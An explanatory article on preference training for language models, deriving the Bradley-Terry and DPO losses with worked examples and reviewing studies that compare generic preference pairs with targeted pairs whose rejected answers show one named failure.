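# Training language models on preference pairs whose rejected answers show named failures

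## What a preference pair is and how models are trained on it

A large language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next. A developer takes two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The prompt and its two marked answers are called a preference pair. The developer then adjusts the model so that answers like the chosen one become more probable relative to answers like the rejected one.

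*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives a practical reason for using comparisons, which is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and one answer recommends ten minutes while another recommends three. Anyone who has boiled eggs can quickly pick the first answer, without having to write one themselves.

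With an added instruction, the prompt becomes "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? Answer in one sentence." A developer could build the following two preference pairs on it.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generic pair | Boil it for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Great question! Eggs are full of protein and easy to cook. Most people boil theirs for five minutes or so, but it really depends on your taste. |
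| Targeted pair | Boil it for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Boil it for about ten minutes. Then cool it in cold water. |

The rejected answer in the generic pair is longer, chattier and vaguer than the chosen one, gives too short a time, and ignores the request for a single sentence. A judge may have preferred the chosen answer because of any of these faults or because of an overall impression. The pair is generic because it comes from ranking whole answers on overall quality, with no control over how they differ. A targeted pair is a preference pair whose rejected answer someone has written or selected to show one named failure. In the example targeted pair, both answers give the same advice, and the rejected one differs only in breaking the format instruction. Another targeted pair for the same prompt might have a rejected answer that keeps to a single sentence but credits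 the ten minutes to a cookbook that does not exist.

The next section discusses whether a model learns more from the controlled difference. For both kinds of pair, the training program takes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and applies the same formula to them.

### From comparisons to scores

That formula needs a link between a comparison, which has only a winner and a loser, and numbers that training can adjust. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Chess ratings rest on an equivalent formula. Each answer has a score, and the probability that one answer beats another depends on the two scores:

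$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "beats". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins about 95% of the time.

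Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The model also gives each answer just one score, which has to combine accuracy, tone, length and obedience to the instruction. The preference label doesn't record which of these decided the comparison.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer such a score. Developers often start from the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. They then adjust its parameters, written $\phi$, to make this loss small on average over all pairs:

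$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The subscripts stand for winner and loser, so $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded preference. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.313 when the chosen answer leads by one point and rises to 1.313 when it trails by one.

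Developers can use a finished reward model to filter a language model's output, for instance by picking the best of many sampled answers. They can also use it for reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. During reinforcement learning, developers subtract a penalty from the score for diverging from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. Without the penalty, the language model can start to produce kinds of text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

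### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning of this kind is laborious because it involves several models at once and the language model has to generate new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The derivation is short and explains why the loss includes the reference model.

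It begins with the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. This problem has a known exact solution:

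$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's score. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving the equation for the score gives

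$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

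The language model's parameters are $\theta$. The logarithm of the ratio in the previous formula, $\Delta_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is the change in an answer's log-probability since preference training began. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

DPO uses the reward-model loss but replaces the reward model's score with $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, \Delta_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues treat this quantity as an implicit reward. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. The loss has no separate drift penalty because the comparison with the reference model already includes one, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

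How hard a single pair pulls on the model follows from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. One term in the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, and the other lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer. The weight in front of the bracket is between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises further above the rejected answer's.

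This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper. After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 higher than under the reference model, and the rejected answer's is 3 lower. This makes the chosen answer about seven times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$ and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. The table compares this case with three others.

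| Situation | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Worked example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Both answers less probable | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Pair ranked wrongly | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5 because the model and its reference model are identical when training begins. An obvious blunder and a tiny slip therefore get the same initial weight. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor. This hazard matters most for pairs whose two answers are almost identical.

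The constant $\beta$ determines how much the model must change before a pair has little further effect on training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the changes in the worked example would give a margin of 2.5, a loss of 0.079 and a weight of only 0.076. A high $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started, because small changes in probability are enough to make the loss small.

The weight matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without it on summaries of forum posts, simply raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones. The resulting model wrote summaries that were mostly the word "when", repeated. They blame the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. On the same task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning at its best setting. Those experiments used models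 of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, but DPO is still in use. Two technical reports from 2026 show what data developers use with it.

### How developers make generic pairs

In the classic procedure, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now often use an automatic scorer instead. This can be a reward model or a judge, which is a second language model that grades answers by following written instructions. The developer samples several answers to a prompt, scores them all, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting pairs from several samples as a common technique, along with having annotators rewrite or edit answers.

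Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, built preference pairs for two open Japanese models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. For each prompt, they drew four answers from their own fine-tuned model. gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, scored most answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, based on usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. It scored answers to one set of safety prompts from 1 to 5 for safety instead. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. When several answers tied for lowest, up to two of them could serve as rejected answers, each in a separate pair.

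Liu and colleagues then discarded many pairs. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap between best and worst was at least 2. Four answers with scores of 9, 8, 8 and 5 yield a pair, the 9 against the 5. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 yield none because the gap is too small, and scores of 6, 4, 3 and 3 yield none because the best answer scores too low. For safety prompts, the best score had to exceed 3 and the gap had to be at least 1.

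The last filter removed any pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, because the model might otherwise learn to write longer or shorter answers regardless of content. This controls length only loosely, since a 300-token answer can still be paired with a 200-token one, and it doesn't control any other difference between the answers. The procedure left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. DPO then trained each model on its pairs for two epochs (passes through the data) with $\beta = 0.5$.

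These pairs are generic, even where the prompts test something specific. For the smaller model, 7,500 of the pairs come from a dataset of instruction-following prompts, but the same general helpfulness judge evaluated those answers as well as the rest. A rejected answer there may have broken the instruction, or it may have followed the instruction and lost on depth or creativity. It is hard to tell how much the DPO stage contributed, because the main evaluation compares the finished models with other models and not with their own pre-DPO versions.

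*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, whose preference pairs for writing and for following instructions were made in two different ways. The report compares the model only with models from 2024 or earlier, so the training method may well be older than the report. For writing tasks, the team made pairs in the standard way, by sampling answers and scoring them with their own reward model. For constraints in instructions, such as a required length, they constructed and annotated the pairs by hand. They say they wanted to teach the constraint itself by contrast, which makes these pairs close to targeted ones, but they do not specify whether each rejected answer broke exactly one constraint and was otherwise sound. The team also included pairs for safety, and trained on the full set of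 over 100,000 pairs for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$.

Li and colleagues compared the model before and after DPO on an in-house test of more than 300 prompts, scored on a three-point scale. The writing score rose from 2.469 to 2.593, and instruction following rose from 2.143 to 2.178. They single out length control as a success, but the gain on instruction following is small. It is smaller than the loss on knowledge questions, from 2.218 to 2.123, which they describe as essentially no change. We can't tell from these numbers whether scored or hand-built pairs work better, because the two kinds served different tasks, the report gives no count for either, and both went into the same training run.

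### On-policy and off-policy answers

The source of an answer matters as well as its quality. An on-policy answer is sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for that model). An off-policy answer comes from another source, such as a person, a different model or an old dataset. Liu and colleagues paired on-policy answers, so the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models each needed their own dataset.

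The term "on-policy" is a little imprecise because the model changes during training, so answers sampled beforehand no longer quite match what it would write. Some developers therefore sample again during training. The term usually covers answers sampled once from the checkpoint at which preference training begins, and it has that meaning here unless a study resampled.

DPO was designed with on-policy answers in mind, since its standard procedure samples both answers from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues used a public dialogue dataset whose answers came from an unknown language model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers to make a reference model. This brought the off-policy answers closer to the model's own output. According to earlier work that Pan and colleagues review, a mismatch between the training answers and the model's own output hurts DPO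 more than it hurts reinforcement learning, but relying too heavily on on-policy answers can make training unstable.

Li and colleagues wanted to train the Bilibili model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for help with writing a computer virus, and they tried two sources for the chosen answer. One was refusals written by people, which they paired with the model's own answer as the rejected one. The other was the model itself, which they induced to refuse through the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. The human refusals had high perplexity under the model, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose abilities it already had. Li and colleagues saw neither problem with the self-generated refusals and adopted that scheme. They give no refusal rates for the comparison, so it is more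 a practitioners' observation than a measured result.

In a targeted pair, a rejected answer that a person or a stronger model writes to display a failure is off-policy, however realistic it looks. A developer can get on-policy rejected answers by searching the model's ordinary samples for ones that contain the failure. Prompting the model to commit the failure, much as Li and colleagues prompted theirs to refuse, gives an answer in the model's own wording, but the model might rarely have produced that answer under the original prompt.

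## Why a controlled difference might teach more than a general comparison

The argument for targeted pairs starts from the fact that a preference label records which answer won but not why. The DPO loss on the generic egg pair is therefore the same whether the judge objected to the five-minute boiling time or only to "Great question!".

A model can therefore lower the loss by learning any difference between the two texts. From the generic egg pair, it could learn to give a longer boiling time. It could also learn to drop the greeting, write less, stop mentioning protein or sound more certain, since each change makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this as a credit-assignment problem, because the data don't identify which features of the chosen answer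 led to the preference. They point to a public dataset whose pairs are two replies to the same Reddit post, with no guarantee that the replies are comparable.

A model could learn far fewer things from the targeted egg pair. Both answers begin "Boil it for about ten minutes". A language model's probability for a token depends only on the text before it, so those words have the same log-probability in both answers and cancel exactly in the DPO margin. The answers first differ at the punctuation mark after "minutes", so the pair can't teach the model anything about boiling times or greetings.

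Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, give this cancellation a mathematical form. They describe each answer by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and approximate DPO as learning one coefficient per feature. Each pair then pushes the coefficients along the difference

$$\delta = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

with the usual DPO gradient weight. A feature that both answers share contributes zero. A feature that differs gets a push, whether or not it had anything to do with the preference.

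With enough data, the effects of features that vary at random cancel out, but the effects of features that tend to accompany winning don't. If greetings are as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones, for example, training pushes the model towards and away from them about equally over many pairs. Length doesn't balance out this way in UltraFeedback, a popular generic dataset. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen answers in a sample of it average 1,305 characters and rejected ones 1,124. More pairs from the same source would favour longer answers in the same way.

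*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models learn from differences other than the labelled one. The team sampled solutions to 3,500 maths problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one with DPO. They built four datasets from the same problems: correct solutions chosen over incorrect ones, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four, even the one with reversed labels, raised accuracy on maths benchmarks from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual arrangement of correct over incorrect did best.

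Correctness was clearly not the main thing this model learned. Lee and colleagues think much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That fits the credit-assignment argument, but the gaps are small. The experiment supports the premise that generic pairs teach something other than their labels, but it had no arm in which the two solutions differed in one controlled respect, so it doesn't show whether controlled pairs would have taught more.

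Controlling the difference still leaves some ambiguity. The targeted egg pair could equally teach a model to obey requests for a single sentence, to avoid a full stop before "Then", or to answer everything in one sentence. Separating these lessons requires other pairs, such as one whose prompt asks for two sentences and whose chosen answer has two.

### What DPO converges to

The effect of irrelevant differences can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Pan and colleagues derive the model that DPO would produce if training reached the lowest possible loss. In their notation, $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a chosen answer to prompt $x$ is $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a rejected answer is $y$.

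The result follows from counting comparisons. Suppose answer A beats answer B 30 times in the data and loses to it 10 times. The loss on those 40 comparisons is lowest when the Bradley-Terry probability of A winning is 75%, which requires A's implicit reward to exceed B's by $\log 3$. If the dataset draws its chosen and rejected answers independently, wins for A occur in proportion to $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$ and wins for B in proportion to $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. The ratio of A's wins to B's is therefore A's ratio of chosen to rejected probability, $\pi_w(A)/\pi_l(A)$, divided by the same ratio for B. To fit every such comparison, each answer's implicit reward must equal the logarithm of its own ratio, plus a constant shared by all answers to the prompt.

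Since the implicit reward is $\beta$ times an answer's change in log-probability, dividing by $\beta$ and undoing the logarithm gives the trained model:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO divides an answer's frequency among chosen answers by its frequency among rejected ones, raises that ratio to a power, and multiplies the result by the reference model's probability for the answer. It then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula holds even if the judges' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't account for why an answer was common among the chosen or rejected answers.

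In this example, a model's answers differ only in whether they invent a source and whether they are long. The reference model does each half the time, independently, and $\beta$ is 1. The two features are also independent in the data. The data rates below are made up for illustration.

| Pairs | Feature | Rate in chosen | Rate in rejected | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Invented source | 20% | 50% | 20% |
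| Generic | Long answer | 70% | 40% | 78% |
| Targeted | Invented source | 5% | 95% | 0.3% |
| Targeted | Long answer | Equal | Equal | 50% |

For length in the generic data, the formula gives long answers a weight of $0.5 \times 0.7/0.4 = 0.875$ and short ones a weight of $0.5 \times 0.3/0.6 = 0.25$. Long answers therefore get $0.875/1.125$, or 78%, of the total. The model becomes wordier because long answers won more often, even if the judges never cared about length.

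The targeted pairs do better on both counts, nearly eliminating invented sources and leaving length unchanged. They reduce invented sources so much because these appear in about 95% of rejected answers but only 5% of chosen ones. The figures are not 100% and zero because the writer may sometimes fail to put an invented source in a rejected answer, or include one in a chosen answer by accident.

A lower $\beta$ changes which of these advantages matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. At the optimum, even the generic pairs would then reduce invented sources to about one answer in a million, but they would also make all but about one answer in 276,000 long. Real training runs stop well before this point. Still, the calculation suggests that the lasting benefit of targeted pairs is less unintended change, because generic pairs can also remove the failure if the optimization is strong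 enough.

### Where the calculation stops applying

The derivation assumes that each pair's two answers are independent draws, and edited pairs break this assumption by design. In the targeted example, independent draws would produce pairs in which a clean answer is preferred to one with an invented source 361 times as often as the reverse. Suppose instead that every chosen answer with an invented source has a rejected partner with the same invented source. The rates in the table stay the same, but an answer with an invented source is now never preferred to a clean one, and the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. The 0.3% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for edited data.

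The direction of the effect is more certain. In the feature model of Cai and colleagues, the first training step depends only on the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, not on how they are paired. For the generic data, that average is 30 percentage points against invented sources and 30 points in favour of length, so the first step pushes the model as strongly towards length, which is irrelevant, as it does away from invented sources. For the targeted data, the average is 90 points against invented sources and zero for length.

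The starting rate matters too. If the reference model invented sources in only 1% of its answers, the same generic data would reduce that rate to 0.25% and the targeted data to about 0.003%. Either way, the improvement is less than one percentage point. A controlled difference is worth the effort only for failures that actually occur in the model's answers.

A more serious objection is that cancellation removes useful lessons along with irrelevant ones. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. One faulty program returns the smallest number. Another picks the largest but returns zero if every number is negative. The second program is much closer to the correct solution, so pairing the two doesn't teach the model to pick the largest number. A model that hasn't yet learned to do so learns more from a pair containing the first program.

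Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, then trained them with DPO on 24,248 coding prompts. The chosen answer was always a verified GPT-4o solution, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. Only the source of the rejected program varied. In all 18 configurations, training on failures from a smaller model produced a better coding model than training on the model's own failures. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 59.73% to 63.28% when the rejected programs came from a 1-billion-parameter model instead of one of the same size.

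They then moved the smaller models' programs to the wrong prompts, so the rejected answers no longer contained errors specific to their tasks. At every model size, DPO on these mismatched pairs still beat DPO on pairs whose rejected answers were gibberish of the same length, by up to 1.28 points. Part of what DPO teaches about coding therefore doesn't depend on the particular mistake in the rejected program.

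This is good evidence that a closer rejected answer isn't always better, but it is weaker evidence against targeted pairs. None of the rejected programs was an edit of the chosen one, so even a near miss by the model itself could differ from GPT-4o's solution in layout, naming and approach. The goal was also to improve general coding ability. A developer who wants to remove one known failure from an otherwise capable model has less use for the broad lessons a model can learn from crude mistakes.

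### What the failure's name does

Developers who build targeted pairs often store the name of the failure with each pair, such as "invented source" or "broken format instruction". Standard DPO doesn't use these names, so deleting them before training would produce the same model. They can only have an effect through how people use them before and after training.

Naming the failure mainly helps with constructing the pairs. A writer or editing model told to "add a source that does not exist and change nothing else" will produce a narrower difference than one told to "write a worse answer". The name also gives a checker a yes-or-no question to ask about each finished pair. Without it, nobody would know what to count to estimate figures like the 5% and 95% in the example.

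Naming the failures also lets developers balance the data. Suppose some rejected answers cite invented sources, and few of the chosen answers cite anything. A model could then lower the loss by never citing sources. A developer who can pull up all the pairs labeled with that failure can notice this and add pairs whose chosen answers cite real sources. Developers can also use the labels to check whether one failure accounts for most of the dataset.

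After training, the developer can measure each failure separately on prompts kept out of the training data. An overall quality score might rise while invented sources become more common, and the developer would notice only by counting them. A developer using a generic dataset can run the same tests, but a bad result doesn't point to any particular set of pairs to repair.

### Training on a written reason

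Some methods do put the reason for a preference into the training itself. Just and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of why each chosen answer was better, and added a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(q \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

Here $q$ is the written reason and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The extra term rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the reason when it is asked to explain the preference. It comes from the rule that the probability of a preference and its reason together equals the probability of the preference times that of the reason given the preference.

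The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which wrote its own reasons for up to 12,000 pairs from each of two generic datasets. GPT-4o compared the results. On one dataset, Orca DPO Pairs, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the fine-tuned model it started from, while the version with reasons needed 3,000. With more data, the version with reasons exceeded 66%. Its answers had an average length of 364, compared with 2,021 for ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues observed that reasons mentioning conciseness lead to shorter answers, so a stated reason seems to affect what the model learns from a pair.

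Models learned faster from general reasons, which name broad qualities such as clarity or directness, than from detailed reasons that pinpoint passages in the answers. This result somewhat weakens the case that specific labels help most, although a named failure such as "invented source" is also fairly general, since it applies across many prompts.

The same paper tested bad reasons. A model trained on detailed reasons shuffled among unrelated pairs won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original reasons. Reversing the meaning of the general reasons gave a win rate of 10%. The content of the reasons clearly matters. But a loss rate of 99% suggests that the shuffled text harmed the model, so this control doesn't show how much of the original gain came from identifying the right difference and how much from extra practice in writing sensible prose about the prompt.

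Reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict allow a cleaner comparison. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the verdict alone can mislead. One prompt asked for adverts with a limit of 100. Human experts marked down one of two answers for exceeding the limit and leaving out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also picked the other answer, but it cited that answer's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters". It matched none of the experts' four reasons, while the larger o3 matched three.

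Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models as judges, on pairs for which human annotators had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The training had two versions, which differed only in the reward. In the first, a judge earned a reward for the right verdict. In the second, it also needed the right verdict to earn a reward, but the size of the reward depended on how many of the human points it listed and how close to the top it put them.

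| | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average on two judging benchmarks, 14B model | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Average on two judging benchmarks, 30B model | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Share of human reasons matched, similar data (25.1% before training) | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Share of human reasons matched, creative writing (23.9% before training) | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judges' reasons worse than before training. The share of listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. It fell to almost zero when the reward included human reasons. The two versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who watched only the verdicts would not have noticed that the reasons got worse. This is the credit-assignment problem in a reward model, where a judge can learn to pick winners from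 cues that have little to do with why those answers won.

A language model trained with this judge also did better, scoring 69.1% on creative writing prompts compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On a set of hard general prompts, the difference was only about two points, and the error ranges overlapped. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

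A written reason is also no use if it merely sounds right. *RationalRewards* (2026) tests the reasons used to train a reward model for generated images. A teacher model first writes a reason while seeing the correct preference. The developers then hide the preference, ask the teacher to recover it with the help of the reason, and discard the reason if the teacher fails. A student model learns from the remaining reasons to write its own without seeing the preference.

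All of these methods leave the two answers as they are and add information about them. Targeted pairs put the information in the answers themselves, so they work with an unmodified DPO program. A developer can also combine the two approaches.

### The CLAIR experiment

The 2024 experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used models that are now old, but it compared minimal contrasts with ordinary pairs under similar conditions. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on four datasets built from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Their own method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), samples an answer from the model and uses it as the rejected one. GPT-4-turbo then revises that answer, and the revision becomes the chosen one.

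CLAIR prompted GPT-4-turbo to improve the answer minimally, making it "clearer, more correct, and more engaging". The prompt named no specific failure, and a single revision could fix several things. In one published example, the revision corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table and also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. CLAIR therefore tests minimal contrast, not named failures.

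Of the other three datasets, one used judged answers from Llama itself, one used judged answers from other models, and a control called Stronger Preferred used chosen answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs. The researchers trained on each with several losses, including DPO and their own anchored preference optimisation (APO), which also specifies whether an answer's probability should rise or fall. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% on it before this training.

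| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Best gain, any loss | Best gain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| On-policy judged | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Off-policy judged | Better of two answers from other models | Worse of the two | 18% | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's separate answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 2.45 | −5.00 |

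The gains are in percentage points on the June 2024 version of the test. The largest, 7.65 points, came from CLAIR pairs with a form of APO and closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo.

The most informative comparison is between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred. In both datasets, Llama wrote the rejected answers and GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen ones, but only in CLAIR is the chosen answer a revision of the rejected one. CLAIR beat Stronger Preferred by 5.55 points with DPO, and by 9.35 points with the APO loss that suited CLAIR best. Under DPO, training on the stronger model's separately written answers made Llama worse. Revisions also keep some of Llama's own wording, which might explain part of CLAIR's advantage. But the chosen answers in both datasets were improbable under the original Llama, so familiar wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

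CLAIR compares much less favourably with ordinary on-policy pairs, which the headline figure doesn't show. Under plain DPO, training on CLAIR pairs raised the June test score by at most 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for pairs of Llama answers judged by GPT-4-turbo. CLAIR pairs beat the judged pairs on this test only when the loss was changed too. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two independent Llama answers, so "minimal" overstates how similar they were.

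The results also varied with the test. Each gain is the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the test itself, and the June test has only 988 questions, so a single score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. On a different set of questions from August 2024, the best gains were 5.95 for CLAIR and 5.35 for on-policy judged pairs. With DPO, the best gains on that set were 5.05 for CLAIR and 5.20 for the judged pairs. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the on-policy judged pairs did better both with DPO and with the best loss for each dataset. A developer who plans to use plain DPO therefore has good reason to avoid pairing a model's answers with a stronger model's unrelated ones, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer minimal revisions to judged samples from the model itself.

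## Choosing the failures and writing the rejected answers

Developers who build targeted pairs must decide in advance what each pair will teach, which was not done in CLAIR. They collect and define the model's real failures, set the share of pairs for each failure, produce the rejected answers, and then check every pair.

### Collecting and defining the failures

Only failures that the model actually produces are worth targeting, so the developer starts by reading the model's answers to prompts like those it will receive in use. A random sample of 300 answers has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of answers. The developer writes a short note on each failure and groups the notes that describe the same one.

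Hossain and Karmaker (2026) give an example of such a grouping in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*. In their task, a model reads two texts about the same thing, such as two news reports of an accident, and must extract four lists: pairs of clauses that agree, pairs that conflict, clauses found only in the first text, and clauses found only in the second. Hossain and Karmaker read 300 errors by Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and sorted them into six groups.

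| Group | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong span | Found the right content but copied the wrong part of it or changed its wording | 22.7% |
| Missed information | Left out a valid clause or pair | 21.7% |
| Wrong match | Chose clauses on a related topic that don't actually agree or conflict | 21.7% |
| Missed counterpart | Listed a clause as unique although related information appears elsewhere | 15.0% |
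| Wrong pairing | Found relevant information in both texts but linked the wrong clauses | 13.3% |
| Confused relation | Found the right pair but put it in the wrong list | 5.7% |

They drew 75 errors from each of the four lists, so the shares don't show how common each error is in ordinary use.

In 23.3% of the cases, the two texts expressed corresponding information in very different words. This difference in wording is a likely cause of errors in several groups, not a failure itself. A failure's name should describe something visible in the answer, because a writer must reproduce it and a checker must recognise it. Causes are more useful for choosing prompts, and in this case a developer could look for texts that make the same points with few words in common.

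Each failure then needs a definition, with one example that counts and one that doesn't. The second example should be a near miss, since people rarely disagree about obvious cases. Definitions for three common failures might look like this.

| Failure | Definition | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The answer cites a publication that does not exist | Citing a cookbook that nobody wrote | Citing a real cookbook for a boiling time it doesn't give |
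| Ignored constraint | The answer breaks an explicit instruction about its form | Three sentences when the prompt asks for two | Two very long sentences when the prompt asks for two |
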